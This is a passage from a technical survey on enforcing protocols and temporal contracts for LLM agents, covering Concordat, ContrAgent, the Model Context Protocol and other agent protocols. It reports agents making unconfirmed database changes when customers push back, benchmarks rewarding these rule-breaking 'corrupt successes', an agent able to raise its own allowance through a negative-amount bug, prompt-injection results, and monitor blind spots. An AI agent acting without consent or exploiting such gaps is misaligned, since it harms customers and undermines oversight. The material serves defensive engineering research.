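The diagnosis workflow can fail in the same way. Its types require a verdict, and the proof ensures that the two models never block each other while reaching one. But if both models wrongly rule out sepsis in their first assessment, their assessments agree, so LLM1 skips the discussion and sends the wrong verdict to the user. This is more likely when the models share the same weaknesses.

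## Protocols and contracts over sequences of actions

An airline can require its agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it, even though nobody can write a rule that determines the right reply to every customer. This requirement restricts the order of actions and leaves the content of each reply open. It is still a specification, because anyone with a record of the conversation can judge whether the agent complied.

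A developer using ZipperGen's message sequence charts has to lay out the whole workflow in advance. Customer-service agents usually choose their own next step, so other researchers limit the agents' options or check each choice before it takes effect.

### Typestate and session types

Programming languages have long had ways to describe the order of actions. Typestate, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced in 1986, makes the operations available on an object depend on the object's state. For example, a program may read a file only after opening it and before closing it. By tracking the file's state, a compiler can reject programs that break this rule before they run.

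Session types specify the order and types of the messages that programs exchange. If one program has the type "send an integer, receive a boolean, end", the other must have the type "receive an integer, send a boolean, end". If both programs follow their types, neither receives a message that its type doesn't allow at that point.

Both methods depend on reading the program's code. A model's next action isn't written in code, so a compiler can't check it in advance. Other software has to enforce the model's side of the protocol while the model runs.

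### States and tools in Concordat

*Concordat*, from October 2026, presents a Python library that does this. Its author, Milad Sikaroudi, defines a protocol by a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀, a set of final states F, and a transition relation δ, which gives the possible next states when an agent takes an action in a state. The actions allowed in state s are

allowed(s) = {a : δ(s, a) is defined}.

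One of the library's examples is an agent that handles refunds.

| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified or denied, depending on the tool's result |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Ask a person to approve | Refunded or denied, depending on the person's answer |
| Refunded or denied | None | None |

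On each turn, the library offers the model only the tools that the current state allows. It also turns off parallel tool calls, because one call might change the state and make another illegal. If the model calls a tool it wasn't offered, the library returns an error without running the tool. The model can request a human decision but can't make that decision itself.

Withholding a tool after it has been used can lead a model to treat the tool's earlier results as unreliable. This happened in the first live run, and Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and a list of the currently allowed actions to every tool result.

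The library checks five conditions when a developer defines a protocol:

- There is at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
- Every state is reachable from the initial state.
- Every state has a path to a final state.

The last condition rules out dead ends. If the developer of the refund agent forgot the approval step, a session could never leave "awaiting approval", so the library would reject the protocol and list the states that cause the problem.

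This condition guarantees that a path to an outcome exists, but not that a session will follow it. If a failed identity check led back to the start instead of to "denied", the protocol would still pass all five checks, and an agent could repeat the identity check forever with a customer who always failed it. Limits on tokens and tool calls end such runs, but the code that enforces them also has to be correct. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative share.

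### Specialised agents that can't skip steps

A company might write one refund agent that follows its rules and let several teams extend it. In ordinary object-oriented programming, a team could add a tool that goes straight to "refunded". Concordat prevents this by comparing the new agent's protocol (the child, C) with the original agent's protocol (the parent, P).

The child's final states must all be final states of the parent. If we delete the actions that the parent doesn't have from any run of the child, the parent must allow the remaining sequence. Whenever the child enters one of the parent's states, the parent must also be able to be in that state at the same point in the sequence.

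The library tests this by searching through pairs (q, K), where q is the child's state and K is the set of states the parent could be in. When the child takes an action that the parent also has, the search updates K by the parent's rules, and the child fails the test if K becomes empty. An action that only the child has leaves K unchanged. If q is also a state of the parent, it must be in K.

Suppose a team adds an "instant refund" action that leads from the start to "refunded". The search begins with the child at start and K = {start}. The new action takes the child to "refunded" but leaves K unchanged. Because "refunded" isn't in K, the library rejects the agent and prints the steps the parent requires. If the team instead adds a fraud check between "verified" and the refund proposal, the child passes, because deleting the fraud check leaves the parent's sequence.

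This test ensures that the child does nothing the parent forbids, but the child may be unable to do some things the parent can. For example, a child in which both of the person's answers lead to "denied" would pass, though it would never pay a refund. The test also checks only names and states, not the code inside the tools. A team could add a tool called "look up history" whose code pays the customer, and the library would accept it if it led to a new state that only the child has.

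### Customers who won't say yes

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. An agent passes a task if the final database matches the expected one and the agent gave the customer the required information. The airline's policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing the database.

The protocol for this test has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent can look things up in both but can change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to "confirmed", and any other customer message moves it back to "chatting".

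The benchmark's customers normally confirm without complaint, so Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time the agent asked about a change, for example with "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. The standard agent had the same tools and policy but no protocol.

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Unconfirmed changes | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
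| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The standard Haiku agent never broke the rule in 50 tasks with cooperative customers. A developer who tested only with such customers would have concluded that the prompt was enough to enforce the rule.

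In one GPT-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but pushed back when the agent summarised the change. The standard agent made a new booking that the customer had not asked for, and failed the task. The Concordat agent asked again and made the one correct change after the customer said yes.

The difference in task success between the standard agent and the Concordat agent is not statistically significant for either model, but Haiku's sample is too small to rule out that the protocol lowers success by up to about 12 percentage points. Most of the apparent drop comes from runs in which the standard agent passed by breaking the rule. In 13 runs only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of those it made the change without a yes, while the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human. At most 101 of the standard agent's 112 passes therefore followed the rule,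 compared with 105 for the Concordat agent.

### What counts as a yes

The Concordat agent's violation counts of zero follow from the design of the test, because the protocol and the measurement use the same definition of "yes". The evidence comes from the standard agent's violations. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found that in 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead".

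Checking for a keyword is a crude test of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The protocol also doesn't tie the yes to a particular change. After a customer agrees to a cheaper seat, the agent can use any tool that changes the database, including the one that cancels the booking, until the customer's next message. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button. A button would help with both problems if pressing it allowed only the change it described.

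The experiment covers one domain and one scripted kind of pressure, and real customers may push in other ways. Sikaroudi also changed the Concordat agent's instructions between the tests of the two models, telling it not to transfer customers just because they pushed back. The better result with GPT-4.1 may be due to the new instructions, the model or chance.

### Temporal contracts in ContrAgent

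A Concordat agent can do only what its protocol lists. ContrAgent, the framework that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, allows every trace except those that break a contract. If developers forget to mention a tool, Concordat therefore blocks it, while ContrAgent leaves its use unrestricted.

Xiao and colleagues write each contract's assumption and guarantee in a version of temporal logic for finite traces. The basic statements are facts that ordinary code can test, such as whether the agent called the refund tool, whether the amount is at most $42, or how many transfers the agent has made so far.

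Every such formula corresponds to a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. ContrAgent can use the same automaton to block a call before it runs or to check a recorded session. The result for a finished trace is definite and repeatable, unlike the probabilities in the agent contracts discussed earlier.

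Contracts over sequences of actions can catch violations that can't be detected by checking one call at a time, because each call is acceptable by itself. For example, a bank might allow at most two transfers per session, or forbid changes to a file after a money-laundering check.

Formal rules also make contradictions easier to find. ContrAgent tests whether the contracts in a library can all hold at once and, if they can't, reports the smallest sets that conflict. Researchers studying OpenAI's Model Spec, which is written in prose, had to infer such conflicts from disagreements among five models.

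### A refund rule, step by step

Consider a contract similar to one of Xiao and colleagues' examples. The assumption A is that every reply from the policy service concerns the right customer's account:

always (policy reply ⟹ account matches).

The guarantee G is that the agent pays no refund before an approval, and never more than $42 at a time:

(no refund until approval, or no refund at all) and always (refund ⟹ amount ≤ 42).

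The automaton for G needs three states.

| Current state | After an approval | After a refund of up to $42 | After a refund above $42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Approved | Violated | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the agent looks up an order, the policy service approves a refund for the right account, and the agent then proposes to pay $50. After the first two steps, the contract is "active", meaning neither part has been permanently broken. The third step would move G's automaton to "violated", which nothing the agent did later could undo. The verdict becomes "fail", so ContrAgent blocks the payment and tells the model which contract the payment would have broken.

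In a second session, the policy service replies with an approval for another customer's account. This violates the assumption, so the contract becomes "idle". If a recorded trace shows that the agent then paid $50, the payment doesn't count as a violation by the agent, and an investigator would start with the policy service. In a live session, ContrAgent can withhold the faulty reply so the agent never acts on it.

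The order of the two failures doesn't affect the final verdict. If the agent pays $50 first and the policy service sends a faulty reply later, the assumption is false for the trace as a whole, so the contract doesn't count the overpayment as a violation. Live monitoring would have blocked the payment before the faulty reply arrived. For recorded sessions, an investigator should check the automaton for G separately.

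Some guarantees can fail only when the session ends, so the logic has to cover finite traces. For example, if every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation message, an unfinished session can't violate the rule, because the agent may still send the message. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such duties at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't carry them out.

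### Which rules fit the language

Xiao and colleagues tested their language on four benchmarks. It worked best on SOPBench, which gives agents explicit company procedures in seven areas of customer service. The contracts raised the share of forbidden tasks that the system blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks, but success on permitted ones fell to 64%.

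The contracts could still enforce only the rules that someone had included. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken a procedure, the contracts caught about 75%. Perfect information about whether the decisive action had succeeded would have added only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining failures to gaps in what the contracts covered.

On a prompt-injection benchmark, the contracts stopped most attacks that had worked on the unprotected agents. Of the attacks they missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some only changed what the agent wrote to the user. The contracts also relied on the benchmark's record of the legitimate targets for each task, such as the right recipient of a payment. A company would have to supply this information itself. On a third benchmark, made up of records of safe and unsafe agent behavior, the contracts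 did better than GPT-4o acting as a judge but missed cases that depended on the meaning of a text.

Two of ContrAgent's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software. A language model helped write the contracts and people inspected them before use, so the results don't show how reliable fully automatic translation from written policies would be.

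### Success scores that miss broken rules

The fourth benchmark, a version of τ-bench, shows why to check the sequence of actions as well as the result. In Sikaroudi's first test with Haiku under pressure, the standard agent made a change without the customer's confirmation in 13 tasks. The benchmark gave full reward for 8 of them because the database ended up in the expected state and the score did not depend on whether the customer had agreed.

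*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received a perfect score. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such cases "corrupt successes" and argues that companies should reject them when agents handle payments or personal data.

How serious this is depends on which rules the agents break. In Xiao and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When every attempt also had to follow the procedures, the figure was 0% in all three domains. But nearly all of its successful sessions broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. In the domain with 59%, violations of the other rules therefore lowered the figure by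 at most one percentage point.

Some violations matter more than a badly timed message. In the telecommunications tasks, 46% of o4-mini's successful sessions violated a group of rules that includes looking up a customer's data usage before acting on it. Counting violations gives both kinds the same weight, so a company has to decide which rules an agent must never break.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

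Agents often use tools through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a widely used standard. An MCP server offers tools, such as a search of flight bookings. Client software passes the list of tools to the model and sends the model's calls to the server.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, each tool has a name and an input schema. It may also have an output schema, which the server's results must fit. As with the invoice reader, a result can fit the schema and still be wrong. The schema of an example weather tool requires the temperature to be a number but gives the unit, Celsius, only in a text description, so a reading in Fahrenheit would pass.

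*MCPGuard* (2026) points out that a machine-readable schema defines the fields of each MCP message, while prose documents cover the order of messages and what each side can handle. For instance, if a client can show the user a form but not a web page, the server must not ask it to open a web page. A schema for single messages can't express this rule, so programmers have to enforce it in code.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server may still change its list of tools over time, but not as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. An airline's server therefore can't wait to reveal the cancellation tool until an earlier call has recorded the customer's agreement, as Concordat does. Either the client must withhold the tool or the server must reject premature calls. The server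 can identify premature calls by storing the state of the conversation under an identifier, which the model repeats in each call.

Model Context Protocol servers can attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that repeating a call does no harm. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers stressed that these hints are not contracts, since a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. They advise developers who need a guarantee to enforce it by other means, such as network controls or a sandbox.

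Even an accurate hint can omit information that a client needs. Suppose an agent orders a $40 refund and the connection breaks before the reply arrives, so the customer may or may not have received the money. Under the July revision, the client has to send the request again with a new number. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that MCP's hints provide neither a key that would let a server recognise the second request as a repeat nor a standard way to undo an action. The tool's developer can add such a key to its inputs, but clients then have to handle each tool's convention separately.

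### Other agent protocols

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, found a similar imbalance across 18 agent protocols. Most have well-developed rules for delivering and formatting messages, but offer agents little help in clarifying a request or checking that they have understood it. A human travel agent asked for a flight to Springfield will ask which Springfield. The protocols deliver the request intact and leave clarification to prompts and application code. Some protocols from the 1990s and early 2000s defined the meaning of messages in formal logic, but their hand-built vocabularies made them hard to extend.

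*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols and found that none defines how agents vote, how to record dissent, or when a decision must go to a person. Agents can send one another votes as ordinary messages, but each developer has to decide how to count them.

Developers can add contracts on top of an existing protocol. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) does this with Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol for teams of agents that write and check software. Each role's contract lists the items it needs and the items it must produce, and work moves to the next stage only after a check. For example, a reviewer must produce a review log, though the contract doesn't require the review to be correct.

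With DeepSeek-V3, the number of failures on a set of short programming tasks fell from 112 to 34. In a search for security flaws in C and C++ code, it fell only from 48 to 44. A language model counted the failures. Mao and colleagues have not tested the contracts separately from the message formats and the stages.

### Results that change inside the client

A valid tool result can lose information after it arrives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server send the same output as both structured data and text. In August 2026, MCP's maintainers acknowledged that a server's developer can't know which form a client will show to the model, and said they aim to standardise "one clear contract".

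In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) sent 18 specially designed results through four libraries for building agents, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain. Patodiya tested whether structured values, error flags and content such as images were still available where a later program would look for them. In 13 cases, at least one library preserved what the program needed and another did not. Google's library met all the main requirements.

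One result was deliberately contradictory, with the decision "deny" in its structured data and "allow" in its text. A program reading what OpenAI's library passes to the model got "allow" under the default settings and "deny" with a documented option for structured output. A similar option in LangChain's library exposed both values, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

Reading the text when the structured field is missing recovers more information but introduces errors. Across 96 readings, this method matched the source 74 times, compared with 49 for a program that used only the structured field. But the method also returned five wrong values and nine values for fields the source had left out.

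Patodiya designed the cases to expose differences, so they don't measure how often results change in practice. The tests did not involve a model. Many of the failures depend on what the receiving program requires. If it treats empty and missing fields the same, 18 of the 21 failures with rich content in OpenAI's library disappear. The tests used the November 2025 version of MCP because three of the four libraries did not yet support the newer software.

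Such differences can undermine a run-time monitor. OpenAI's library keeps the structured data for the application and by default passes only the text to the model. In the conflicting case, a monitor reading the structured data would find "deny" while the model reads "allow". If a contract's assumption depends on that decision, the monitor would check it against information the model never received.
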